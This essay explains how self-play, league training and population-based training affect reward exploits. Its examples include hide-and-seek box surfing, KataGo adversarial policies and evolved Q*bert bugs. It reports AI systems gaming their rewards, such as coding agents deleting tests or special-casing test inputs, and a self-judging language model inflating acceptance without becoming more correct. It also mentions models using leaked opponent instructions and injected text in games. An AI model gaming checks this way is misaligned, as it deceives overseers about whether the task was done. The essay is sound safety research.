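# How self-play, league training and population-based training can amplify reward exploits

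## Reward exploits, self-play and training in populations

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes so as to score higher the next time. A reward exploit is behaviour that earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring or the training environment, rather than by doing the task the designers intended. It is also called "reward hacking", and some authors prefer "specification gaming". Researchers have collected dozens of cases in systems ranging from simulated robots to language models that write code.

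Many well-known systems of the past decade trained by playing huge numbers of games against copies of themselves, or in groups whose weaker members periodically copied what the stronger ones had learned. Both methods strongly favour whatever wins, so they may find exploits sooner and spread them more widely. They could also have the opposite effect, because an opponent can punish an exploit and a selection rule based on the right measure can remove it.

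### A boat race and its vocabulary

When a program learns to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, that program is the *agent*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what is on the screen. In current systems, a neural network computes that choice, and training adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it computes. The *reward* is the number the agent receives as it plays, in this case the game's points. *Hyperparameters* are settings of the training process, such as how much the weights change at each adjustment. Engineers usually fix them in advance, and a bad choice can ruin a training run.

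In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on CoastRunners, assuming that its score would reflect how well it raced. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, recounts how the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

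Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this kind of mismatch into a formal definition. Call the score that the agent trains on the proxy, and the score that would capture what people want the true reward. Write proxy(π) and true(π) for what a policy π earns on average under each. The two scores are hackable if there is some pair of policies π and π′ for which

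proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then appears to be an improvement but makes the result worse. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner values the first result at 1 and the second at 2. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no policy scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner.

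That second result is a lucky exception. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the agent can use any policy, including those that act partly at random, a pair of scores is always hackable unless one is constant or both rank every policy the same way. So nearly any imperfect score can be exploited, and the practical question is whether training reaches the exploit. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises this standard as too restrictive for much the same reason. It also points out that a proxy can fail to produce the best behaviour without the outcome being something people would call hacking. The informal definition is more useful for counting cases.

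### Flawed scores, flawed simulators and weak opponents

The boat in the lagoon followed the rules of its game, but points were a poor measure of racing, and the fix is to reward something else. Other exploits need a different fix. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which separate agents control the individual soldiers of a small army, has produced both kinds. One came from a flaw in the score. The designers at first rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields. Some enemy shields grow back, so the agents learned to let them recover and shoot them down again repeatedly instead of finishing off the enemy.

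In other early experiments on the same benchmark, the agents' rewards rose, and the researchers took this for progress until they watched the games. The armies had learned to run out of the zone in which the agents had control, and StarCraft II's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle for them. Rewarding victory was reasonable, and the fault was in the simulator, which handed over control. The designers fixed it by changing how the boundary worked. Dharna and colleagues call the line between faults in the reward and faults in the simulator fuzzy. If the designers had instead added a penalty for leaving the zone, the same behaviour would have looked like a mistake in the score.

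Both problems can arise in a single task for coding agents. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes training in which an agent must fix a bug in a real software project and is rewarded when hidden tests pass. Passing the tests only approximates a correct fix, and agents have earned the reward by deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, or making the program exit early with a success signal. A badly prepared copy of the project may also contain its later version history, where the agent can find the human fix.

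The term *environment exploit* covers any use of a flaw in a simulator or in the rules of a game, whether or not the agent still reaches the stated goal. A separate term is needed because some agents use a bug to do exactly what they are rewarded for, like the hide-and-seek players that "surf" on boxes to reach their opponents. Whether that is a failure depends on what the designers wanted. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) place such tricks on the same spectrum as the celebrated moves invented by the Go program AlphaGo, and concede that there is no objective way to tell a clever solution from an undesirable one.

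An agent can also exploit a weakness in its opponent rather than a fault in the scoring or the environment. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an agent solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. With less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, the agent won more than 97 percent of its games against a KataGo set to play at superhuman strength. The wins were scored correctly and the board worked as it should, but KataGo had a blind spot that let the agent capture a large group of stones. The agent beats KataGo and KataGo beats human professionals, yet ordinary amateurs beat the agent. Wang and colleagues treat this circle as the sign of such an exploit. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences, and none withstood newly trained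 attackers.

A few cases fit more than one category. Wang and colleagues' first attack lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attack therefore depended on the rules as well as the opponent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 student tournament in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by requesting a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include it, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

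These borderline cases are rare enough that the general distinction between exploiting a weak opponent and exploiting the reward is still worth keeping. Self-play is meant to reward agents for exploiting weak opponents. If every win of this kind counted as a reward exploit, the claim that competition amplifies reward exploits would be true by definition and could not be tested.

### Learning against copies and in groups

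*Self-play* means training an agent against current or past copies of itself. The opponent improves along with the agent, so the games stay at a useful level of difficulty. In practice, developers mix old copies with new ones to guard against forgetting. OpenAI Five, which learned the team battle game Dota 2, played 80 percent of its games against its latest version and 20 percent against earlier ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains the danger of forgetting with rock-paper-scissors, where training cycles from an agent that favours rock to one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the areas where self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise.

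A *league* is a stored collection of current and past agents that serve as one another's training opponents. DeepMind built one for AlphaStar, its system for the strategy game StarCraft II, after finding that training against a mixture of past copies did not make its agents strong enough. Main agents try to beat everyone, while *exploiter agents* train to beat particular opponents and so expose their weaknesses. The term "exploiter" refers to exploiting other players, not bugs in StarCraft. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note that an exploiter's own strategy need not be sound.

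Engineers have long trained many networks side by side with different hyperparameters and kept the best one at the end. *Population-based training* (PBT), introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017), lets networks copy each other during training and needs no opponents. From time to time, in the *copying step*, a low-scoring network replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one. It then changes the hyperparameters slightly and continues training. (The paper's term for the copying step is "exploit", which is unrelated to exploiting flaws.) The *selection score* determines which networks copy which others, and it may differ from the reward on which each network trains.

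Developers can use either self-play or PBT without the other. For example, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues used self-play alone to train the hide-and-seek agents in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Because the two methods can be separated, it is possible in principle to find out which one is responsible for an exploit.

### How exploits could multiply

Opponents change which behaviours are rewarded. *TStarBot-X* (2020) observes that an opponent is part of the learner's environment, so a new opponent amounts to a new environment. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) give the example of a solitary player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to enclose as much territory as possible. Once the player has found the best solution, which is to line the edge, there is nothing left to learn.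 Adding a second player with white stones turns the task into Go. They call the sequence of new problems that competing learners create for one another an *autocurriculum*. In their account, a learner tries new behaviour because the old behaviour has stopped working, even if nothing in its training encourages it to explore.

The same logic applies to bugs. An agent gains nothing from a glitch that takes effort to trigger while ordinary play still wins. Once opponents have learned to stop ordinary play, the glitch may be the best option left, and the reward starts to favour it. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a related danger for language-model systems in which one part writes problems and another solves them. The choice of problems can evolve to strengthen whatever false signal the solver has come to rely on.

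Other agents can create a flaw that would not exist without them. Dharna and colleagues describe PAIRED, a method in which one program designs training levels for two players and earns the difference between their scores. This is meant to produce levels that are hard but possible. When its inventors tried it on a robot-control task, the designing program appeared to tell the two players apart, and it pushed noticeably harder against one while making the task easy for the other. The gap between their scores widened and training failed. The inventors never fully worked out how the program distinguished the players.

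Competition can also remove exploits. Wang and colleagues remark that self-play tends to find and remove an agent's easily discovered weaknesses. This protects against mistakes in play, but it protects against a bug in the simulator only if the game gives the other side a way to block it.

Searching in parallel is a simpler mechanism. Suppose that in one round of training a single agent has a chance e of stumbling on a given flaw. It misses with probability 1 − e, and N agents that search independently all miss with probability (1 − e)^N. The chance that at least one finds the flaw is therefore

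1 − (1 − e)^N.

With e = 1 percent and N = 40, the chance that at least one agent finds the flaw is 33 percent per round. The group would need about three rounds on average to find it, compared with 100 for a single agent.

However, 40 agents also use 40 times the computation, and one agent that trains for 40 rounds has the same 33 percent chance of finding the flaw. On these assumptions, a population finds exploits sooner but uses just as much computation to find them. Real populations can be more or less likely to find exploits than these assumptions imply. Agents with varied hyperparameters may reach places that a single agent never would, but agents with a common ancestor tend to search alike, which makes them less likely to find the flaw than the same number of independent agents.

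Without copying, an exploit that one agent in 40 finds stays with that agent, though an engineer who keeps only the top scorer at the end may still pick that one. Copying passes the exploit to agents that never found it, and on down the *lineage*, the chain of ancestors and copies. The copying step spreads an exploit that raises the selection score, but overwrites one that raises only the agent's own training reward and leaves the selection score low. Jaderberg and colleagues say only that the two numbers should be correlated, so either outcome is possible.

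### What would count as evidence

A clean test would train agents on the same flawed task in four ways: alone, with competition, with copying, and with both. Each group would get the same total computation and enough repeat runs to separate an effect from luck. The researchers would compare how often exploits appear, how early, and in what share of the agents. Exploits raise the training score, so the researchers would have to watch the agents' behaviour instead, as the StarCraft researchers eventually did, or use a *held-out grade*, a score from tests that the agent never sees during training.

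*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a language model that trained by self-play on school mathematics problems and served as its own judge. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. These figures directly measure a reward exploit, but attributing it to self-play would also require a comparison with a model trained against the same judge without self-play.

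*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) compared an agent that both plants and repairs software bugs with versions that did only one or the other. The self-play agent performed better, but the paper did not compare how often each version used exploits. Baker and colleagues likewise compared their competing agents with agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. They examined which skills each group acquired, but did not count how often either group used a flaw in the physics.

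## Hide-and-seek agents that used flaws in their physics simulator

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to find out whether agents that played a simple contest for long enough would learn to use tools without being rewarded for it. The agents did, but both hiders and seekers also found ways of moving themselves and their surroundings that real physics would not allow. The researchers recorded roughly when the most famous of these tricks appeared and how the other team responded. Few other cases offer such a record, so hide-and-seek is a good place to start asking whether competition leads agents to find exploits.

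### The rules of the game

Two teams of one to three agents play in a square arena built in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that many robotics researchers use. Boxes and ramps are scattered among fixed walls and rooms, and the layout changes from game to game. Some boxes are long enough to serve as walls. An agent moves by applying a force to its own body, and it can turn on the spot. It can grab an object in front of it and drag it, or lock the object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. It sees other players and objects only when they are in front of it and nothing blocks the view, and sensors measure its distance to surrounding surfaces.

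According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, a game lasts 240 moves. The seekers are frozen for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to run off or rearrange the furniture, and nobody scores during this period. At every later move, each hider receives +1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. A hider whose team stayed out of sight throughout would score 144 points. The only other term is a 10-point penalty for an agent that strays too far outside the play area, so no part of the score depends on touching a box or a ramp.

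The agents trained by self-play with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Each agent acted on its own observations and memory. During training, a second network estimated how much reward was still to come, and it also received information about objects and players that the agent could not see. OpenAI used the same training system as for its Dota 2 players, at a similarly large scale. Benson reported in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that about 4,000 games ran in parallel and that the agents played nearly 500 million games in five days.

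### From chasing to surfing

Baker and colleagues distinguish six stages. The counts below are running totals.

| Stage | New behaviour | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running away and chasing | Both | Early games |
| 2 | Building shelters | Hiders | About 25 million |
| 3 | Using ramps to get over walls | Seekers | About 100 million |
| 4 | Locking ramps out of the way | Hiders | About 110 million |
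| 5 | Box surfing | Seekers | About 380 million |
| 6 | Locking the boxes too | Hiders | About 458 million |

At each stage, one team learns to counter the other's latest strategy. Once the seekers can chase, the hiders learn to block the doorways of a room with boxes and lock them in place so that nobody can pull them away. Chasing doesn't work against a sealed shelter, and after another 75 million games the seekers learn to push a ramp up to the wall and climb in. The hiders counter this after only 10 million more games, using part of the preparation phase to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena, far from the shelter's walls, and lock them there.

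None of this surprised the researchers, who suspected that the agents would go no further. The next strategy appeared after about 270 million more games, which made up some 70 percent of all the training up to that point. A seeker would bring a box to one of the locked ramps, walk up the ramp, get onto the box and ride it across the arena to the hiders' shelter. Baker told Benson that this box surfing was probably what surprised the team most. After roughly 78 million more games, the hiders had learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

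### Why a box can carry its rider

The simulator moves an agent, which has no legs or wheels, by applying a force to its body in whatever direction the policy chooses. On the floor this looks like walking, but the simulator applies the same force whether or not the agent is touching the floor.

Imagine an agent of mass m standing on a box of mass M and holding on to it with the grab action. A person in that position who tried to walk forward would push backward on the box with their feet. Since the person is also gripping the box, the forces between them cancel out, and neither goes anywhere. In the simulator, the force F on the agent has no counterpart pushing back on the box. It works like a tow rope attached to the agent, and the agent's grip passes the pull on to the box. By ordinary mechanics the two then accelerate together at

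F / (m + M) − μg,

where μ measures the friction between the box and the floor and g is the strength of gravity. Whenever this number is above zero, the box moves and the agent can steer it.

Riding a box is useful because the boxes are tall enough for a seeker on top to see over walls and get into a shelter from above. They are also too tall to climb from the floor, as Quanta Magazine notes, so the seeker needs a ramp.

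Seekers could have surfed from the first game, but it became worth doing only because of the hiders' ramp defence. At first, pushing a ramp up to the shelter gets a seeker inside much more often than surfing would, because surfing takes more steps and more of them can go wrong. Training therefore favours the ramp. When the hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena, that method almost never works, and surfing that succeeds once in a hundred games would then be an improvement. The defence also has a gap, because agents can still walk up a locked ramp.

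The same reasoning may explain why surfing took so long to appear. A seeker has to move a box to the edge of the arena, away from the hiders, climb a ramp that leads nowhere, get onto the box, grab it and steer. None of these steps earns a reward until the last one brings a hider into view, so an agent that learns by trial and error has to complete nearly the whole sequence by chance before the reward can strengthen any of it.

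### Ramps through walls and hiders out of bounds

Surfing is the exploit whose appearance is dated, but the agents also found others. The earliest builds of the arena had no outer boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders used their head start to pick up a piece of wall and run backward with it indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. The designers put walls around the play area and also added the penalty for leaving it, apparently in case the agents found a way past the walls.

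Packt Hub, a technology news site that covered the release, gives a milder version, in which hiders carried off a box and learned to run endlessly only in rare cases when there was no penalty. The two descriptions may refer to different builds, one with no boundary of any kind and one with walls but no penalty. Either way, seekers only had to chase hiders for running away to be rewarded, and they learned to chase in the first stage.

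Two more exploits came from the way the simulator handles contact between solid objects. Programs of this kind calculate motion in small time steps. At the end of a step, two objects may overlap slightly, and the program then applies a force to separate them. With enough pressure at an awkward angle, this correction can send an object somewhere it could not go in reality. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle so that it passed through the wall and out of the arena. The seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Quanta Magazine says the simulator prevents impossible things such as agents walking through walls, but it evidently restricted ramps less.

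Nobody has published when these two tricks emerged, but each is useful only against particular opponents. Throwing away a ramp helps hiders only if seekers use ramps, and launching over a wall helps seekers when hiders are behind one. Removing the ramps is a more thorough defence than locking them. Seekers cannot get onto a box without a ramp, so hiders who used one bug to remove every ramp would also have prevented surfing, which relied on another bug.

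How many of these behaviours count as failures is partly subjective. Surfing exploits the environment, but it is a doubtful example of a reward exploit because it does lead seekers to the hiders. Dharna and colleagues classify the whole episode as a flaw in the environment, though they admit that the endless running could have been classed as a flaw in the reward, since the designers changed both the environment and the reward to stop it. Baker and colleagues were enthusiastic about surfing, but the discussion at the end of their paper lists it, along with running away behind boxes and abusing the physics, as unwanted behaviour that better methods of building environments should prevent. They had hoped for strategies that people might use.

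### When a penalty only buys time

The penalty for leaving the play area looks like a simple fix, and it suits endless running because it penalizes the behavior that trick requires. It would do less against a trick that earns reward inside the arena. Suppose that in a variant of the game the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and could do this by trapping the seekers. Suppose also that they tended to discover the trick while dragging boxes around at the edge of the arena, and that without a penalty this took them 100 million games.

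A penalty for leaving the area would then make agents try fewer things near the boundary, so they might take 400 million games to find the trick instead. Once they had found it, the penalty would no longer matter much, because trapping the seekers would earn reward whether or not the hiders left the area.

With a delay like that, a researcher who added the penalty and stopped after 300 million games would see no trapping, and the repair would appear to have worked.

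### Scale, variety and a shared network

Batch size, the amount of play used for each update to the network, strongly affected how far the agents got. With batch sizes of 8,000 and 16,000, the agents never reached the fourth stage in the number of games OpenAI allowed them. At 32,000 and above they did, and larger batches then shortened the training time without much changing the number of games needed. A likely reason the smaller batches failed is that a new strategy rarely succeeds at first, and a few successes in a small batch are hard to distinguish from noise.

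Surfing is useful only after the ramps are locked, and the agents in the small-batch runs never reached that stage. Those runs alone would have made the simulator look sound, even though it had the same flaw that agents exploited in the larger-batch runs.

In the main experiment, the team sizes, objects and layout changed between games. Baker and colleagues found that the sequence of stages was fairly robust as long as they kept this variation, but that fewer stages appeared when they reduced it. In some of the runs with less variation, the hiders settled for running away with a box as a movable shield, a cruder version of the endless running in the early builds. Small rule changes also had large effects. For example, giving each agent its own lock, so that teammates could not undo one another's work, greatly increased the training the agents needed.

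Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) independently repeated part of the experiment in *SRL*. They built their own large-scale training system and ran hide-and-seek on it with the same environment, network and PPO settings. Their agents reached the ramp-locking stage up to five times as fast as the originals. In an arena twice the size, which the original study had not tried, reaching that stage took almost twice as long on the same hardware. They describe four stages, ending with locked ramps, and do not report surfing. Because they were measuring their system's speed and used ramp locking as the endpoint, their results are not evidence that surfing would fail to reappear. However, surfing still lacks the independent confirmation that the first four stages have.

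The original hiders and seekers all used the same network with the same weights, so an exploit could spread without PBT or any other kind of copying between networks. When a seeker in any of the 4,000 parallel games surfed to a shelter, the resulting adjustment changed the policy of every agent in every game. A single lucky ride would have had little effect, since the trick had to work often enough to stand out in the very large batch of play used for each adjustment.

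Using one network for both teams may also have helped the seekers learn to drag a box to a ramp, which they later need to do to break into shelters. From the second stage on, hiders spend much of their time dragging boxes into position, and some of that skill could have carried over to the seekers.

Baker and colleagues also tried giving each agent separate weights. These agents still went through all six stages but needed more experience. This could be because each network had to discover surfing for itself, but each also learned from less play, which would slow down any skill, legitimate or not. The result therefore shows that surfing can emerge without a shared network, but not how much sharing speeds up exploits in particular.

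### Did competition speed up the discovery?

Competition clearly changed which behaviours earned reward, but it is harder to say whether it led the agents to find bugs sooner than they otherwise would have. Opponents are not necessary for finding such bugs, since simulated evolution had exposed similar flaws in physics programs long before.

The study's closest equivalent to a control is a set of agents that had no opponent and earned reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. This approach, called intrinsic motivation, requires defining what counts as a situation. In the simplest version, the program tracked only the positions of the boxes on the floor, and the agents moved the boxes a lot. When the definition included everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, they moved the boxes far less. OpenAI describes the resulting behaviour as seemingly undirected, compared with the recognisable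 shelters that the competing agents built.

This is reasonable evidence that competition produces more purposeful use of objects, but it provides little evidence about bugs. An agent rewarded for unfamiliar situations might well earn reward from being thrown into the air or watching a ramp disappear through a wall, at least under the fuller definition. The researchers cared about tool use, so they compared how much the agents and boxes moved and did not count such events.

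A later paper, *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023), comes closer to the experiment one would want. It includes a task that turns the third stage of hide-and-seek into an ordinary learning problem, in which a single seeker trains against a hider whose policy never changes. The task has one box and one ramp, and the seeker earns reward by using the ramp to get into the hider's room. Training concentrates at first on easy starting positions, with the ramp already against the wall and the agents next to it.

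The same design could test whether surfing depended on continued competition. A researcher would take the hiders from the fourth stage, freeze their policy so that they always locked the ramps, and train only the seekers. If the seekers discovered surfing after about as many games as in the original experiment, the hiders mattered only because they created a situation in which the bug was useful, and a designer could have done the same by locking the ramps by hand. If surfing took much longer to appear, or never appeared, the competition itself would have mattered more.

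The timing in the original study gives some support to the first possibility. During the 270 million games between ramp locking and surfing, the hiders developed no new stage of play either. For most of the search, the seekers faced much the same defence, which is not very different from facing frozen hiders. The arms race produced ramp locking within about 110 million games, but finding a way around it looks more like long, ordinary trial and error. If so, competition gave the seekers a reason to use the bug but did little to help them find it efficiently. Small adjustments in the hiders' play could still have helped the seekers without showing up as a new stage, so this remains a guess.

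Recent agents that start with general knowledge reach some of the same strategies with very little competition. *AgentGarten* (2026) describes a version of hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by a pretrained model that sees the arena through computer-generated images and acts by writing short programs. After every round of five games, each side reviews what happened and writes down lessons for the next round. The hiders were building shelters by the fourth round, and the seekers were using ramps by the tenth, within 50 games. According to the paper, this should not be read as a measure of efficiency, because the model already knew about ramps and walls from pretraining, while the 2019 agents started with no knowledge.

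*AgentGarten* reports neither surfing nor ramp locking, the move that made surfing worthwhile, so its agents may never have had a reason to try surfing. General knowledge speeds up the discovery of strategies that a person would think of. It is less clear whether this knowledge helps agents find the quirks of one simulator, and ten rounds are too few to tell.

A strong opponent might also encourage cheating more directly, if a model that expects to lose an honest game looks for another way to win. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested something like this with language models in three two-player games, including *Battleship*. Each model had access to one file that leaked its opponent's instructions and another that let it insert text into what the opponent would read. The researchers described the opponent as very weak, very capable or cutting-edge, or gave no description. Use of the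 files varied considerably between models and between games, but for most models the description changed the rate by less than one standard error, which is too little to distinguish from chance. These models were responding to a sentence in their instructions, whereas the seekers trained over hundreds of millions of games, in which a stronger defence could affect what they learned. The result is evidence against the idea that a strong rival is enough by itself to make a trained model cheat, but it doesn't show what training against one would do.

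### When an opponent can stop an exploit

The last of the six stages is evidence that self-play can also suppress exploits. The hiders learned to lock the boxes, without any engineer intervening, because they were losing points to surfing seekers. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this kind of training self-correcting, because agents that exploit one another's weaknesses also give one another a reason to change.

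Locking the boxes did not fully correct the exploit in hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to do it. This is probably because a team of one or two hiders often runs out of time before locking every box, and a seeker needs only one loose box to ride. Locking boxes also left the hiders less time to work on the shelter. The simulator still applied the same force to agents that were off the ground, so surfing would have worked again as soon as the hiders stopped guarding against it. Removing the flaw permanently would have required a change to the program, such as letting agents push themselves along only when they are touching the floor.

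The hiders had a reason to respond because, apart from the boundary penalty, whatever one team gains the other loses. If a trick adds ten points to each seeker's total, it takes ten from each hider's, so training pushes the hiders towards anything that would stop it. The same was true of every other exploit, including those the opponents never managed to stop.

The seekers often had no way to respond. Hiders who ran off into an endless arena had a lead of 96 moves, and a seeker of the same speed could not catch up however much it learned, so the designers had to fix the problem. Hiders could also put a ramp out of reach by pushing it through the outer wall while the seekers were still frozen. Surfing was unusual because the hiders had both warning and time to respond. The seekers could not start until the preparation phase was over, and the hiders could use that phase to lock the boxes.

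An opponent also has no incentive to stop an exploit that doesn't reduce its own reward. Suppose both teams had found a way to slide across the floor at twice the intended speed, and neither gained an advantage over the other. Neither would have earned more reward by stopping the sliding. The designers would have objected because they wanted physically realistic behaviour, but neither team was rewarded for realism.

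Some games even reward one agent for helping another exploit a flaw. In PAIRED, for example, the level-designing program and the player it favoured both gained when the gap in scores grew. Dharna and colleagues suggest that this player may have learned to return to situations in which the program could recognise it, which would have made the flaw easier to exploit.

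## Exploits found by evolution without an opponent

The hide-and-seek study did not measure how many exploits agents would find in the same physics without an opponent. The nearest substitute for that comparison comes from evolutionary algorithms, which make many variants of a program, score each one and build the next generation from the best. The variants compete for influence on the next generation, but in the cases below each does its task alone. None can block another's trick or make ordinary behaviour stop working, so an opponent cannot explain the exploits.

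### An evolution strategy for Atari games

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether a method from the 1970s, the canonical evolution strategy, could train a modern neural network to play eight Atari video games. The network had about 1.7 million weights. It received the last four screen images and chose a joystick movement. Training started from random weights and repeated four steps:

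1. Make 798 copies of the current network and add small random numbers to the weights of each copy.
2. Let each copy play one game and record its score.
3. Rank the copies by score and keep the best 50.
4. Average the random changes that produced those 50, giving more influence to higher ranks, and apply the average to the current network.

If θ stands for the current weights, εᵢ for the random change in the copy ranked i-th, and σ for the size of the changes, the new weights are

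θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀).

The influence wᵢ is proportional to log(50.5) − log(i), and the fifty values add up to 1. The top copy therefore gets about 8 percent of the influence and the fiftieth about 0.02 percent.

This makes it hard for one lucky copy to take over, as it could in a method that copies whole agents. If a single copy finds a bug, the network moves only about a twelfth of the way towards that copy, while 49 other changes move it in other directions. The exploit survives in later generations only if networks near the average can also trigger the bug.

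### A million points in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms to change their colour while avoiding enemies, and completes the level by changing them all. The evolution strategy found two other ways to score and used those instead.

In one exploit, the agent collects some points, waits until an enemy is right next to it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, and the agent repeats the trick indefinitely. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the agent loses a life each time but earns enough points for a new one, which would mean that the game works as programmed and its points are a poor measure of play. Lehman and colleagues, a group that includes Chrabaszcz and Hutter, instead report that a known bug stops the game from counting the agent's death.

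The other exploit was new. The agent completed the first level and then jumped between platforms in what looked like a random pattern. The game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the agent gained points rapidly until the time limit ended the game. It finished with nearly a million points, while the best earlier score was around 24,000. The game's counter goes no higher than 99,999, so it rolled over many times. The researchers could not explain the bug, and the original developers of Q*bert, who had worked on a different version, had not known about it.

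The trick was unreliable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the same weights in 30 games, each starting after a random wait of up to 30 idle moves, and 22 games ended with a low score. The network always chose its top-rated move, so the games probably differed only in the initial wait. Anyone who watched just one game would most likely have missed the bug.

The exploit was also rare across training runs. The best of three runs averaged 263,242 points, consistent with eight scores near a million and 22 ordinary ones. The other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137 and showed no sign of the bug. It also did not appear in three runs of a related evolution strategy from OpenAI, the best of which averaged 12,775. After about a fifth of the training time, no run of either method had averaged more than 8,275.

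The same algorithm missed skills that a child would learn. In Seaquest, a submarine game, its agents dived to the bottom and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen. A search therefore doesn't have to be especially powerful to find an obscure bug, but there must be a path of small changes that each raise the score. One run in Q*bert happened to find such a path.

The size of the rewards may also have mattered. Many reinforcement-learning systems for Atari clip every reward to +1 or −1, so a large reward counts no more than a small one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards. They believe this drew agents in other games towards high-value targets, sometimes away from the main objective.

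In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) reached 999,975 points on Q*bert with a very different search that also had no learning opponent. Their program, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It restores one of them, makes random moves from there, and saves any new situation or any better route to one already in the archive. Ecoffet and colleagues do not say how the program earned its Q*bert score. It also came just short of a million in several unrelated games, so the score alone is weak evidence that it found the same bug.

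### When averaging discourages an exploit

Evolution strategies can also exploit rewards less than ordinary reinforcement learning does. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give short answers, using 30 altered copies in each round. They rewarded answers only for being close in length to the shortest correct one. For "Name one primary color", three meaningless characters could therefore score as well as "Red".

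The evolution strategy was compared with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to the same question against one another. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak or absent. A stronger penalty prevented this. The evolution strategy reached similar rewards without any such penalty, and none of its runs produced nonsense.

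Their explanation for why the two methods differ is that an evolution strategy improves the average score of a whole neighbourhood of networks, so a network that cheats successfully is of little use if slightly altered versions of it fail. They say they still lack direct evidence for this, and the comparison covers one model and one simple task.

Averaging over altered networks does not guarantee that evolution will avoid fragile exploits. The Q*bert bug depended on the exact start of the game, but it evidently worked often enough in networks with slightly different weights to survive. Averaging directly penalises sensitivity to small changes in the weights, but not sensitivity to the starting position.

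### Free energy and a weightless aircraft

Evolution can also exploit simulators, because they only approximate physics. Lehman and colleagues recount how Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures made of blocks in the 1990s. His simulator at first used Euler's method, the simplest way to calculate motion, which treats speed and force as constant during each short time step. The resulting errors are small when movement is slow but can build up when it is fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the errors added energy that propelled them through the water at high speed.

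A weight on a frictionless spring shows how this can happen. If x is its position, v its speed and ω a measure of how fast it oscillates, its energy is proportional to v² + ω²x² and should never change. In each step of length Δt, Euler's method replaces x with x + vΔt and v with v − ω²xΔt. Inserting the new values shows that every step multiplies the energy by

1 + (ωΔt)².

When ωΔt is 0.01, the energy takes about 6,900 steps to double. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, doubling takes only 70 steps, so selecting for speed in such a simulator partly selects for rapid oscillation.

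Sims's jumping creatures exploited a separate fault, an error in the collision code that threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. After Sims patched the faults, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that did not break the laws of physics.

Cheney and colleagues ran into a related problem with soft robots built from small cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have just a few cells, and during the long steps their undersides sank into the ground. The simulator applied a corrective force to push them back out, and these pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor. The robots exploited the same kind of correction that hide-and-seek agents used to launch themselves into the air, but they did so without an opponent.

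The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the program set its time steps. Further work with the system produced robots that crawled like inchworms or galloped like horses.

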